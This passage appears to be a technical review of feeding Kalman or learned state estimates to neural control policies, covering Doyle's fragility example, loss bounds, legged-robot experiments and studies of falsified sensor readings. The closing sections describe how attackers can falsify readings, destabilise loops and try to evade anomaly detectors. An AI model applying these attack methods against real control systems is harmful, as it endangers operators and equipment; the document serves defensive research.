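Szita and Lőrincz conclude that two standard learning algorithms, TD(0) and Sarsa(0), still converge when they learn from Kalman estimates. Their learner uses a quadratic cost formula and a known linear model, so the result does not extend to neural networks.

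A weaker form of separation holds much more widely. Kreidl (2025), in *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information*, explains that a single controller that sees all the readings can do as well with the state's whole probability distribution as with the readings themselves. In LQG that distribution is Gaussian and its covariance is known in advance, so the mean is enough. In other problems the spread of the distribution can matter too. Suppose a filter estimates that a drone is one metre from a wall. The best speed depends on whether the typical error is 1 cm or 50 cm, but a certainty-equivalent policy flies at the same speed in both cases.

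### The assumptions, and what a neural policy does to them

The two water tanks, with a neural policy controlling the pump, violate most of the assumptions:

| Assumption | What it does in the proof | Water tanks with a neural policy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear plant | Keeps the effect of an error proportional to the error | Fails: outflow follows the square root of the level, and the pump stops at 0 and 10 volts |
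| Quadratic cost | Leaves no term that combines the action with the size of the error | Fails: the cost is the distance from the set point |
| Readings linear in the state, whatever the action | Makes future errors independent of the action | Holds: each voltage is proportional to a level |
| Zero-mean Gaussian noise of known size | Makes the Kalman estimate the true average | Roughly right for ordinary noise, wrong for falsified readings |
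| Correct model | Cancels the effect of the actions on the error | Approximate at best |
| Optimal full-state controller | Supplies the rule that acts on the estimate | Training finds an approximation |

The separation principle does not guarantee that a neural policy will do well on an estimate. The policy may still do well, but the evidence has to come from weaker theorems or from experiments.

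### How an optimal filter can make the loop fragile

Even a controller that meets every assumption is optimal only for the plant in its model, so engineers ask how far the real plant can depart from the model before the loop becomes unstable. In continuous time, the full-state controller remains stable at any actuator strength above half the assumed value, and it tolerates up to 60 degrees of phase lag. A digital version has smaller guaranteed margins, which approach the continuous-time margins as the interval between steps shrinks.

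In 1978 John Doyle showed with a two-state example that a Kalman filter in the loop can remove these margins:

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_2 + mu + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v$$

Here $m$ is the actuator's true strength, which the filter assumes to be 1. The cost is $q(x_1+x_2)^2 + u^2$, the disturbance $w$ has intensity $\sigma$ and the sensor noise $v$ has intensity 1. The optimal controller is $u = -f(\hat{x}_1+\hat{x}_2)$ with $f = 2+\sqrt{4+q}$, and the optimal filter applies the gain $d = 2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}$ to both states. The loop can be stable only if

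$$1 - \frac{d+f-4}{2df} \;<\; m \;<\; 1 + \frac{1}{df}$$

Both $d$ and $f$ are at least 4, so the upper limit never exceeds 1.0625. Raising $q$ and $\sigma$ together pushes both limits towards 1. With $q = \sigma = 60$, $d$ and $f$ are both 10, and an actuator just over 1% stronger than assumed makes the loop unstable. The same controller acting on the true state would be stable at any actuator strength above 0.2 times the assumed value.

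The fragility comes from the filter's prediction. With an exact model, actions cause no estimation error. When $m$ differs from 1, the prediction leaves out $(m-1)u$, so each action adds an error to the estimate, and the controller then acts on that error. This creates a second feedback path whose strength grows with the product of the two gains, so at high gains a tiny mismatch is enough to destabilize the system. A full-state controller has no such path because it acts on the plant's true state. The plant in this example is unstable without control, but stable plants can also have arbitrarily small stability margins.

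The example also applies to false readings, although Doyle did not discuss them. In a linear loop with one sensor and one actuator, multiplying the readings by $m$ affects stability exactly as multiplying the actuator's strength by $m$ does. An attacker could therefore destabilise the loop when $q = \sigma = 60$ by inflating every reading by slightly more than 1%. The changes to the readings would be tiny at first and grow with the state until they reached the budget ε.

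A neural policy has no guaranteed stability margins for a filter to remove. But if a designer tests the policy's robustness on the true state and adds the filter afterwards, those tests don't cover the control loop that will actually run.

### Recovering the margin

Doyle and Stein (1979), in *Robustness with observers*, offered a remedy that brings the loop's behaviour as close as desired to that of the full-state controller. The designer tunes the filter as if a strong extra disturbance entered the plant together with the actuator's command. The filter then relies less on its prediction of what the action did and more on the readings. The method became known as loop transfer recovery, and according to *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025) it matured quickly, even for plants with many inputs and outputs.

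For Doyle's plant with $q = 1$, the characteristic polynomial of each loop gives these ranges:

| Arrangement | Actuator strengths that keep the loop stable | Filter gain on $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| True state, no filter | above 0.47 | none |
| Optimal filter for Doyle's disturbance, $\sigma = 1$ | 0.92 to 1.06 | 4.2 |
| Filter tuned for a disturbance at the actuator, intensity 1 | 0.91 to 1.08 | 4.2 |
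| The same, intensity $10^6$ | 0.52 to 6.05 | 47 |
| The same, intensity $10^{12}$ | 0.47 to 167 | about 1,400 |

The last column shows the drawback. The filter is no longer optimal for the real noise, and at the higher gains it passes on much more of that noise and more of any rapid falsification. *The LQG/LTR procedure for multivariable feedback control design* (Stein and Athans, 1987) therefore treats the method as a weighted trade-off between several properties of the loop. The H∞ filter involves a similar trade-off.

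According to the lecture slides *LTR General Concepts* (2021), full recovery is possible only if the plant has as many sensors as actuators and is minimum phase. Roughly, the second condition rules out plants that first move the wrong way, like an aircraft that sinks briefly when the pilot pulls up. Recovery makes the filter behave like an inverse of the plant, and for such plants the inverse is unstable.

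### A bound on the loss

*Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on how much a certainty-equivalent policy can lose when the plant is nonlinear. Such a policy would be optimal if it received the true state, but it acts on an estimate instead. The estimate can come from any estimator, even one that simply returns the latest reading. The paper's assumptions are a finite number of steps $T$, bounded costs, and the existence of an optimal full-state policy.

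They also assume smoothness. In the simplest version, taking the same action in two states a distance $D$ apart gives immediate costs that differ by at most $L_cD$ and probability distributions of the next state that are at most $L_PD$ apart in Wasserstein distance. This is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

The quality of the estimator enters through a single number for each step:

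$$\eta_t = \sup_{h_t}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,d(x_t, \hat{x}_t(h_t)) \mid h_t\,\big]$$

The history $h_t$ contains all readings and past actions, and $d$ is the distance between the true state and the estimate. For a given history, the expectation averages this distance over the states that are still possible under the model. The supremum takes the largest such average over all histories, so η is a worst case over sensor readings but an average over the noise.

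Let $\Lambda_t$ be the steepness of the optimal full-state cost, meaning the most that the lowest achievable remaining cost can change per unit of distance between states. The theorem then says

$$\text{loss from step } t \;\le\; 2\Big[\kappa_t + \sum_{\tau=t}^{T-1}\big(\rho_\tau\Lambda_{\tau+1} + \kappa_{\tau+1}\big)\Big], \qquad \kappa_t = L_c\eta_t, \qquad \rho_t = L_P\eta_t + \eta_{t+1}$$

The loss is the policy's expected cost minus that of the best policy with the same readings. The term $\kappa$ covers errors in judging the immediate cost, and $\rho$ covers errors in predicting the next estimate. The factor of 2 allows for the estimate overstating the cost of the best action and understating the cost of the chosen one.

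Take three steps with $L_c = 1$, $L_P = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.1$ throughout. Then $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.19$. At the last step only the immediate cost remains, so $\Lambda_3 \le 1$. One step earlier, $\Lambda_2 \le L_c + L_P\Lambda_3 = 1.9$. The bracket is

$$0.1 + (0.19\times1.9 + 0.1) + (0.19\times1 + 0.1) = 0.851$$

and the loss is at most 1.702. Errors of 0.1 could change the three immediate costs by only 0.3 in total, so the bound is fairly loose even here.

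The bound grows with the horizon, and over 100 steps the same constants give 362. If $L_P$ is 1.1, meaning deviations in the plant grow by 10% a step, the bound is about 578,000, so the general formula gives almost no assurance for an unstable plant over a long run. Feedback may keep the true $\Lambda$ far below the value this recursion allows, but the designer would have to show that separately.

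The bound contains no term for how steeply the policy's action changes with the estimate, because the policy is exactly optimal for the estimated state, and an action that is optimal there is nearly optimal for a nearby true state. A trained network is only approximately optimal, and may be far from optimal at some inputs that training rarely covered. Adversarial perturbations exploit such inputs, so the theorem does not account for a main weakness of neural policies.

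### Actions that improve the estimate

Bozkurt and colleagues point out that certainty equivalence is the wrong approach when the controller can accept a penalty to take a measurement that reveals the true state. A policy designed for a known state never takes the measurement, because it would be worthless if the state were already known. Suppose the target is equally likely to be on the left or the right, a wrong guess carries a penalty of 10, and measuring carries a penalty of 1. Guessing then has an average penalty of 5 and measuring first has a penalty of 1, but the certainty-equivalent policy always guesses. The theorem still holds, but η is large and so is the permitted loss. For the same reason, such a policy would never check a suspicious sensor against a backup if the check carried a penalty.

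The conflict is less obvious when ordinary control actions affect what the sensors pick up. Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations*, keep every LQG assumption except one. Their readings are bilinear, which in the scalar case means

$$y = (c_0 + c_1u)\,x + v$$

A thermal sensor on a circuit behaves this way, because heat is proportional to current times voltage. The Kalman filter still gives the exact distribution of the state, but its gain and error covariance now depend on the action. If $c_0 + c_1u = 0$, the reading contains only noise.

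In their two-step example, suppose that the action the separated controller would choose happens to be the one that blinds the sensor. The part of the expected cost that depends on the first action is then

$$2.405u^2 + 0.253u + \frac{0.0295}{(0.126 + 2.405u)^2 + 0.045}$$

The separated controller minimises the first two terms and picks $u = -0.053$. The fraction, the cost of entering the second step with a poor estimate, peaks at exactly that value. The sum there is 0.65. Moving to $u = 0.14$ or $u = -0.25$ lowers it to 0.20, and lowers the total expected cost from about 4.98 to 4.52. The separated controller has thus chosen a local maximum of the cost. Sattar and colleagues prove that this happens when the sensor noise is small relative to the uncertainty about the state, so a good sensor makes the problem worse. If the separated action is far from the blinding one, it is still close to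 optimal.

*Learning and Control Beyond Linearity*, a 2026 tutorial by Sattar, Jedra and colleagues, describes a more severe failure. If $c_0 = 0$ and the initial estimate is zero, the separated controller applies no action. The resulting readings then carry no information about the state, so the estimate stays at zero and the controller never acts. If the plant is unstable, its state grows without bound. Relinearising around each new estimate, a common remedy for nonlinearity, gives the same controller. The tutorial also reports simulations of a six-state plant in which planning with both the estimate and its covariance reduced the control cost by close to 40%, mainly by avoiding inputs near zero. No method yet guarantees stability for this class of problems.

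A policy trained on the true state has no reason to learn such actions. Training it on the filter's output could give it one, because poor estimates would then hurt its performance during training. It would probably also need the filter's covariance as an input, since the best action depends on both the estimate and the covariance.

### What falsified readings do to η

Bozkurt and colleagues do not analyse attacks, so the consequences for falsified readings are inferred here from their definitions. The expectation in η uses the model's own noise, so a designer who calculates η from a Kalman filter's error covariance will get the same value whether or not someone falsifies the readings.

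In the earlier scalar plant with $a = 1$, the estimate's error has a standard deviation of 0.31, so the average distance, and thus η, is about 0.25. A constant offset of 1 in the readings eventually shifts the estimate by 1 and raises the average distance to about 1.0. The bound is proportional to η in the smooth case, so the permitted loss should be four times what the designer calculated.

If the attacker's change to each reading has a hard limit ε, the designer can put it into the calculation. For a linear filter and a falsification fixed in advance, the triangle inequality gives

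$$\eta_{\text{attack}} \;\le\; \eta + \Gamma\varepsilon$$

where $\Gamma$ is the filter's worst-case amplification: 0.31, 1 and 1.63 for the scalar plants with $a = 0.9$, 1 and 1.1. A policy that acts on the latest reading has $\Gamma = 1$ on all three. On the unstable plant, then, the filter gives the better bound while ε is small compared with the noise, and the worse one when ε is large. An attacker who chooses each change after observing the true state could make the worst history worse than this formula allows.

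An adaptive attack undermines the theorem in another way. In the model, η is a property of the plant and the estimator, so the designer can change the policy without recalculating η. But if the attacker computes the falsification against the policy, changing the policy changes the falsification and therefore η. The theorem's comparison also becomes less informative, because it measures the loss against the best policy that receives the same falsified readings. If those readings contain little information about the plant, that policy may perform badly too.

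## Experiments with ordinary noise and delay

In experiments without an attacker, a filter usually helps a neural policy, and it usually helps more if the policy was trained with it. Filters added after training have given their best results in studies of delayed sensor readings.

### Balancing a pole with a cheap camera

McAllister and Rasmussen ran a tightly controlled comparison in 2016. A simulated cart had two seconds to swing up a pendulum and balance it, using a camera that recorded 30 frames per second. The camera's typical error was 3 cm in position and 0.03 radians (1.7 degrees) in angle. Velocities came from the differences between successive frames, so an angle error of 0.03 radians became a velocity error of 0.9 radians per second.

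They compared four methods, each with the same 22 seconds of recorded data and the same learned model of the cart. Each method optimised its policy on predictions from that model and then controlled the cart 100 times:

| Filter in the predictions | Filter in operation | Uncertainty about the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Included | Baseline |
| No | Yes | Included | Better than the baseline |
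| Yes | Yes | Ignored | Nearly perfect in prediction, far worse in operation |
| Yes | Yes | Included | Best |

Including the filter in the predictions helped so much because it led to a policy that reacts more strongly to tilt. Near the upright position, the policy optimised with a filter pushed the cart with 81.7 newtons per radian of tilt, compared with 39.1 for the one optimised without. Raw camera noise in the angle alone makes the force fluctuate by about 1.2 newtons at the lower gain, and would make it fluctuate by 2.5, a quarter of the maximum force, at the higher gain. Optimising for raw noise therefore produces a weak reaction. Adding a filter afterwards smooths the input but leaves the reaction weak, and the cart often fails to catch a falling pendulum.

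The stronger reaction has a drawback that the experiment did not test. If a falsified reading shifts the estimated angle by 0.03 radians, the better policy initially pushes the cart about twice as hard in the wrong direction. Training behind a filter may therefore offset some of the filter's protection.

The third method in the table shows the risk of ignoring uncertainty about the model. Its predictions included the filter but treated the single most likely model as exact, so the optimiser tuned the policy to a cart slightly different from the actual one.

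### Training the estimator and the policy together

Legged robots are a harder test because they usually cannot measure their speed over the ground. A conventional Kalman filter infers it from leg movement and foot contact, which works badly when the feet slip. In *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator*, Ji, Mun and colleagues (2022) replaced that filter with a small network on Mini Cheetah, a four-legged robot. The network estimates the robot's speed, the height of each foot and the probability that each foot is touching the ground. It learns from true values from the simulator while reinforcement learning trains the policy on the network's current estimates, so the policy is exposed to the estimator's errors throughout training.

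In simulation, the researchers compared this with a policy that had no estimator and with one that trained on the true state and received an estimator afterwards. The figures are root-mean-square errors in metres per second:

| Arrangement | Deviation from commanded forward speed | Deviation from commanded sideways speed | Error of the estimated forward speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No estimator | 0.173 | 0.096 | – |
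| Estimator added after training | 0.136 | 0.100 | 0.060 |
| Estimator and policy trained together | 0.111 | 0.071 | 0.024 |

The estimator added afterwards helped with forward speed but not sideways speed. Joint training improved both and more than halved the estimator's error. Ji and colleagues suspect that the jointly trained policy avoids movements that make the estimator unreliable. A policy trained on the true state would not learn to do this, just as it would not learn the informative actions described in the previous section.

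On the real robot, they also tested a certainty-equivalent policy, which had trained on the true speed and now received the output of a linear Kalman filter:

| Arrangement on the real robot | Top speed, normal ground | Top speed, slippery plate | Deviation from commanded forward speed, slippery plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on true speed, Kalman filter added | 2.18 m/s | 2.19 m/s | 0.326 m/s |
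| No estimator | 3.20 m/s | 3.14 m/s | 0.289 m/s |
| Estimator and policy trained together | 3.33 m/s | 3.25 m/s | 0.287 m/s |

The robot with the added Kalman filter was about a third slower than the one with no estimator, and it followed commands less closely in five of six tests. Whether a policy has learned to work with its estimator's particular errors seems to matter more than how accurate the estimator is. When the researchers ran the same Kalman filter in the background while jointly trained policies controlled the robot, its speed estimates were more accurate than the network's in six of eight comparisons, so poor accuracy doesn't obviously explain the worse performance.

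The filter's error also depended on whether the policy used its output. On the slippery plate, its error in forward speed was 0.158 m/s when the policy used its output and between 0.053 and 0.117 m/s when it ran in the background. This may be because a wrong estimate changes how the robot moves, which makes the next estimate worse. But each test command lasted only one second, and the comparison changes both the type of estimator and the training, so the contribution of joint training alone on the real robot is uncertain.

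### Later legged robots

Several groups have since adopted joint training. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model* (2026) applies it to a much heavier machine. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-Based Locomotion for Resource-Constrained Quadrupeds with Exteroceptive Sensing* (2025) applies it to a robot with little computing power. These papers show that the method is practical, but they are not further evidence that it beats an estimator added later.

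Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Adaptivity and Safety*, compared an estimator trained jointly with the policy to one fitted after the policy had finished training. Their network estimates a four-legged robot's payload, its centre of mass and the friction of the floor from the last 50 sets of readings. During joint training, the policy receives a blend of true and estimated values so that a poor early estimator does not hold back its learning. The estimator fitted afterwards tracked the payload much less accurately than the jointly trained one.

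Joint training also had a disadvantage in the same project. The robot switches to a second policy when a collision threatens, and the estimator had not trained on the movements that policy produces. Under that policy, the payload estimate was wrong by more than half a kilogram until the researchers trained the estimator further, alternating between the two policies. An estimator fitted closely to one policy may need retraining whenever the policy changes.

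Some designers still train the estimator after the policy. *Discovery of skill switching criteria for learning agile quadruped locomotion* (2025) trains a speed estimator on 215,000 samples collected with finished policies. *Reference Free Platform Adaptive Locomotion for Quadrupedal Robots* (2025) compares a learned estimator with the manufacturer's built-in estimator on a real robot. In one of the paper's two designs, training on four types of robot instead of one cut the difference between the two estimates of sideways speed from 0.20 to 0.12 m/s. Because the manufacturer's estimator may also differ from the robot's true speed, a smaller difference does not necessarily mean that the learned estimator is more accurate.

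The choice between a network and a Kalman filter depends partly on what can go wrong. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) uses a network because a robot with two failed legs may drag its body along the ground, which violates the usual assumptions about foot contact. *Safe Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation via Combined Model and Learning-based Control* (2026) keeps the Kalman filter and adds a network that corrects errors in the filter's model. The network learns from motion-capture recordings of the real robot, and the policy then trains in simulation with the network's corrections included.

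### Whether the reward should shape the estimator

In joint training, the designer can train the estimator to match the true state or to produce whatever internal quantities lead to more reward. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Humanoid Locomotion with World Model Reconstruction*, found that mixing the two goals can be disastrous. Their network reconstructs 192 quantities from a humanoid robot's past readings, including cleaned versions of those readings, and the policy receives only these reconstructions. The algorithm does not change the estimator's weights when it adjusts the policy to increase reward.

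In simulation, the average error in following the commanded speed was 0.156 with this separation and 0.318 for a policy that had memory but no reconstruction. When the researchers also let the reward adjust the estimator, the two goals pushed its weights in different directions, the error rose to 0.693, and the robot did not learn to lift its feet properly.

An estimator trained only on the control reward avoids that conflict. In *Observer-Feedback-Feedforward Controller Structures in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Mattson and Wigren (2023) trained a recurrent network as an observer and a second network as the controller in this way. On a simulated linear plant with ten state variables, a linear transformation of the observer's output closely matched the true state. A single large recurrent network also held the state in its memory, but it learned more slowly and controlled the plant less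 accurately. In a simulation of the two water tanks, with a sensor only in the lower one, the single network kept the pump voltage oscillating even when conditions were constant. Both designs had memory, so the experiments support using a compact state estimate but do not compare filtering with no filtering.

Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Representations in State-Space Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, built the Kalman equations into the policy network. Their layer predicts the next value of an internal state and corrects it with a gain, and it is trained by reward alone. The network also sets the assumed noise level at each step from its current inputs. The gain can therefore fall when a reading looks unreliable, unlike that of an ordinary linear Kalman filter, but an attacker might also be able to raise the gain.

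They added random noise to the readings in nine simulated control tasks. The Kalman layer was best or about equal to the best in five of them, and across all nine it clearly outperformed the same layer without the correction step. But as the noise increased, the layer without correction held up better than the Kalman layer on a running two-legged robot, and a transformer held up better on a reaching arm and a task of moving a point mass to a target. In a separate test with noise on both readings and actions, the correction step worsened the performance of a walking four-legged robot. The researchers suspect that its many sensors would require further tuning.

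Two further tasks from the same paper help to separate the benefit of filtering from that of memory. The scores are normalised returns, so higher is better:

| Policy input | Noisy cart-pole | Noisy pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Latest reading only | 0.225 | 0.406 |
| Memory layer without Kalman correction | 0.528 | 0.639 |
| Memory layer with Kalman correction | 0.535 | 0.677 |
| Standard recurrent network (GRU) | 0.486 | 0.701 |
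| True state | 1.000 | 0.946 |

Most of the improvement here comes from having any kind of memory. The Kalman correction adds little on the pendulum, and its effect on the cart-pole is smaller than the statistical error. Comparing a filtered policy only with a memoryless one will therefore overstate the filter's contribution.

Luis and colleagues also tried giving the policy the variance of the estimate as well as its mean, which theory suggests should help in nonlinear problems. Adding the variance did not improve the overall result. The noise level was constant within each task, so the variance may have contained little useful information.

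### Filters for late readings

A delayed reading correctly describes an earlier state, so an estimator given the reading's age and the actions that followed it can calculate forward to the present state. *Decoupled Delay Compensation* (Mednikov and Gal, 2026) does this for teams of simulated agents that send each other their positions and speeds over a slow, unreliable link. The method uses policies trained without delay and does not change them.

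Suppose a message arrives that is six steps old. The filter corrects its estimate for the moment when the other agent sent the message, then predicts six steps ahead with a learned dynamics model. The policy receives the prediction. The filter stores the corrected estimate separately and starts from it when the next message arrives, so errors from the forward prediction do not build up. If no message arrives, the filter keeps predicting.

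In the two tasks with fixed delays of 6 and 12 steps, this add-on filter performed about as well as a method that builds delay compensation into training. The filter helped most with a two-legged walker whose parts are controlled by different agents. The walker collapsed at even the shortest delays without the filter, but kept walking over a much wider range of delays with it.

Two ablations show which parts of the filter matter. Replacing the learned model with a simple one, in which objects keep moving and gradually slow down, made the filter fail on the walker and on a jointed arm. Removing the Kalman correction, so that the model only predicted forward from the latest message, made no difference without noise but made the walker perform much worse at 10% and 20% noise. The exception was Buzz Wire, a task in which agents steer a shared object along a path. There the simple model worked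 as well as the learned one, and the correction brought no benefit, with the version without it doing slightly better at 10% noise.

This success is consistent with the cart-pole result. The policies here had trained on accurate, up-to-date inputs, which the filter largely restored, so there was less of a mismatch to remove. The cart-pole policy had been optimised for raw noise and had become too cautious. Mednikov and Gal still name joint training as a next step, because a policy that received the filter's uncertainty could learn to act more carefully when messages stop.

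Wikman, Proutiere and Broman (2026), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays*, train the policy on predictions from the start. The time an action takes to reach the machine is not known in advance, so the policy sends a table of actions, one for each possible arrival time, and bases each on a prediction of the states the machine could be in by then. The researchers recorded delays on a university WiFi network and replayed them in simulated robots. The two-legged walker's return was 4,425 with this method, 2,696 with the best alternative and 514 with a standard policy that trained under the same delays but acted directly on late readings.

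Most of the alternatives wait as long as the longest possible delay before every action, which hurts their performance badly when long delays are rare. When the researchers configured those methods for shorter delays, the new method was best in 15 of 25 comparisons.

Forward prediction can make false readings more harmful on an unstable plant, and the effect grows with the delay that the filter compensates for. In the earlier scalar example with $a = 1.1$, any error that remains after the correction grows by 10% with each predicted step, so a 12-step prediction multiplies it by about 3.1 before the policy receives it.

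### How much time the estimators take

An estimator can be slow because it needs time to compute or because it needs several readings before it can recognise a change. The measured computing times are mostly short compared with the interval between actions:

| System | Computing time | Interval between actions |
|---|---|---|
| Learned estimator for Mini Cheetah | 0.007 ms | 10 ms |
| Linear Kalman filter for Mini Cheetah | 0.034 ms | 10 ms |
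| Estimator and policy on the robot with little computing power | 1.83 ms | 20 ms |
| Sun and colleagues' humanoid, whole model | about 5 ms | 20 ms |

Mednikov and Gal's filter takes about 7 ms to compensate for a six-step delay, because it has to run its model repeatedly. That would be fast enough for a control loop that acts 50 times a second, but far too slow for one that acts a thousand times a second.

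The need for more readings caused a longer delay on Mini Cheetah. The network detected foot contact about 0.04 seconds late, or four control steps, one of which was communication delay. At its top speed on normal ground, the jointly trained robot covers 13 cm in that time. Ji and colleagues attribute the lag to the give in the real robot's chain drive and rubber feet, which the simulator did not reproduce, and to the network's use of past joint readings at intervals of 0.02 seconds. A faster processor would not remove this lag. The lag formula for the scalar filter does not apply to such a network, so designers have to measure the lag on the robot.

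### Raw readings that bypass the filter

The errors in these experiments were random or came from slipping feet and slow networks, not from an attacker. Luis and colleagues describe one "adversarial" episode, in which the first readings point to the wrong answer and the Kalman layer waits for more evidence. Those readings were an unlucky random draw that the researchers picked out by hand.

Many of the designs would also let an attacker bypass the filter. The policies of Mini Cheetah, the hydraulic robot, and Zhong and colleagues receive the raw readings alongside the estimates. The network of Luis and colleagues connects the latest reading directly to the policy's output layers. Mednikov and Gal filter only the messages from other agents and assume that each agent's own readings are perfect. Giving the policy raw readings makes sense against ordinary noise, because the policy can compensate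 for a poor estimate, but it also lets falsified readings reach the policy unfiltered.

The cart-pole policy and the humanoid's policy have no such bypass. They act only on estimates, so they depend completely on the estimator. Sun and colleagues warn that an estimation error could crash their robot in unfamiliar situations, though this didn't happen in about 20 hours of outdoor testing.

Replacing a Kalman filter with a network can also remove the alarm, because a residual detector needs predicted readings to compare with the actual ones. Mini Cheetah's network outputs speeds, foot heights and contact probabilities but no predicted readings, so a designer who wanted an alarm would have to add a separate predictor. The humanoid's network does output cleaned readings, which a designer could compare with the originals, but an attacker who knew the network could look for false readings that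 stay close to their cleaned versions.

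## Experiments with attacks on the readings of a filtered policy

Learned filters restore much of a policy's performance when the attacker ignores them. When the attacker takes the filter into account, the results range from almost no change to complete failure, and some of the better ones probably come from weak attacks. All the experiments ran in simulation.

### Redundant readings on a pendulum

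One of the earlier experiments relied on readings that overlap. Gupta and Yang (2018), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Observer Design in Autonomous Systems under Cyber Attacks*, simulated a cart that balances a pole, using a ready-made neural policy. The policy received five readings: the cart's position and speed, the pole's angular velocity, and the sine and cosine of its angle θ. The attacker could change only the sine. Genuine readings always satisfy

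$$\sin^2\theta + \cos^2\theta = 1$$

A falsified sine normally breaks this equation, so an observer can correct the readings by changing them to values that satisfy it. The observer was a neural network that had to learn such relationships without a model of the plant. It had no memory, so it corrected each set of readings separately.

The attack limits were multiples of the sine's standard deviation during normal balancing, about 0.008, or half a degree of tilt. With no observer and a limit of 2 standard deviations, an attacking network learned to ruin the policy's performance after about 1,900 episodes of training. Gupta and Yang then kept the policy fixed and trained the observer and the attacker against each other, with limits of 2, 4 and 8 standard deviations. The observer usually restored the reward to nearly its maximum of 80 when the changes were small, but the method failed when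 they were large.

This was an adaptive attack, because the attacker trained against the observer and policy together. Gupta and Yang also prove that if the networks can approximate every strategy to within some margin of reward, there is a pair of networks for which neither side can gain more than three times that margin by changing only its own network, though training may not find that pair. In the alternating version, each side trained for only 15,000 steps at a time (15 full-length episodes), so the attacker may never have had time to exploit a particular observer fully.

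The redundancy was also unusually convenient because the simulated cosine is exact. It gives the size of the tilt whatever the attacker does to the sine, so only the direction has to come from the other readings. A real cosine sensor would help much less, because the cosine hardly changes near the upright position. With an error of 0.001, an upright pole and one leaning by 2.6 degrees, nearly three times the smallest attack limit, could produce the same reading. And if a single angle sensor supplies both values, an attacker who falsifies the angle changes both together and the equation still holds.

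### Detecting and replacing false readings

Xiong and colleagues looked for inconsistencies over time instead. Their detector and denoiser, which process readings before they reach an already trained policy, are both recurrent autoencoders. Each compresses a sequence of readings, with some randomness, into a small code and then reconstructs the readings from that code.

The detector learns to reproduce readings from normal operation, so it should reproduce falsified ones badly. It raises an alarm if any component of the reading $o$ differs from its reconstruction $o'$ by more than a threshold $C$:

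$$\max_i |o_i - o'_i| > C$$

Only then does the denoiser's output replace the reading. To train the denoiser, the researchers needed falsified readings paired with true ones. They recorded 10 to 20 million normal readings for each robot and falsified them afterwards. Two of their four attacks can work on recorded data:

| Attack | Method | Used to train the denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite | Moves the action as far as possible from the normal one | Yes |
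| Q-function | Induces the action with the lowest predicted future reward | Yes |
| Optimal | Uses a second policy, trained to minimise the reward | No |
| Enchanting | Plans a harmful series of actions and falsifies readings to induce them | No |

The attacks occurred only at vulnerable moments, such as when a robot was about to fall. The tests covered five simulated robots. Each had one policy trained with the TD3 algorithm, which always gives the same action for the same input, and one trained with PPO, which chooses its actions partly at random.

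In the main test the attacker was unaware of the defence, which raised the reward in all 40 combinations of robot, policy and attack. For each robot, the table gives the combination that left the defended policy with the least reward:

| Robot and policy | Attack | Under attack, no defence | Under attack, with defence | No attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3 | Opposite | 390 | 2,219 | 3,506 |
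| Walker2d, PPO | Optimal | −38 | 1,393 | 3,980 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | Optimal | 833 | 3,765 | 7,634 |
| Ant, PPO | Q-function | −157 | 1,042 | 5,538 |
| Humanoid, PPO | Enchanting | 396 | 1,695 | 4,429 |

An attacker who ignores the filter can still reduce one of the Ant policies to 19% of its normal reward. Averaged over the four attacks, each of the ten policies kept between 57% and 96% of its normal reward. Without an attack, the policies earned 91 to 100% as much reward with the defense as without it, because the detector classified at least 95% of normal readings correctly.

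The denoiser also worked against the two attacks that were missing from its training data. Under the opposite attack, its average error was about 0.03 for Hopper, where the attacker could change each input by up to 0.075, and about 0.02 for Ant, where the limit was 0.15. Xiong and colleagues prove that, for a smooth policy, the lost reward is at most a constant times the denoiser's largest error. They measured only the average error, which gives little information about the largest error.

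They also compared their defence with ATLA, a method that trains the policy itself against a learned attacker. The defence had the higher average reward under attack in six of ten cases and the higher worst-case reward in five. The comparison was biased towards the defence, because the attacks on the defended policies ignored the detector and the denoiser, while the attacks on ATLA, which has no filter, took account of the whole system.

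### When the attacker knows about the filter

Designers cannot rely on keeping a policy's parameters secret. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attacker who has no access to them, only recordings of the task being performed safely. The attacker trains a substitute policy on these recordings and uses it to compute false readings. An attacker with recordings of a filtered control loop might be able to imitate the filter in a similar way.

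Xiong and colleagues repeated their four attacks, this time giving the attacker full knowledge of the defence. They computed the false readings against the denoiser and policy together and added a term meant to avoid triggering the detector. The largest further loss was 28%, for the TD3 policy for Ant under the opposite attack. Its reward fell from 3,516 to about 2,530, or 44% of normal.

But the reward rose in 23 of the 40 combinations. The reward of Hopper's TD3 policy rose 63% under the opposite attack, to about 3,620, which is more than the 3,506 it earned with no attack. Xiong and colleagues attribute the rises to the randomness in the two networks and to the difficulty of deceiving the detector and the policy at once.

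Those reasons may explain why the attack was hard to compute, but a reward that rises when the attacker knows about the filter is evidence of a weak attack. Such an attacker can still use the unaware attack, so the best adaptive attack can't leave the policy with more reward than the unaware one does. Unless a rise is due to chance differences between runs, the search missed the best attack. The reward tables give no standard deviations, so it is unclear how many of the rises were due to chance.

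One possible cause is that the formulas in the paper's appendix don't match the attack described in the main text. According to the main text, the attack should shrink the difference between a reading and its reconstruction, since that difference sets off the alarm. The formulas instead maximise the distance between the reconstruction and the true reading. The falsified reading always lies within ε of the true one, so moving the reconstruction far from the true reading also moves it away from the falsified one. If the experiments used these formulas, the attacks made an alarm more likely, which partly defeated their purpose.

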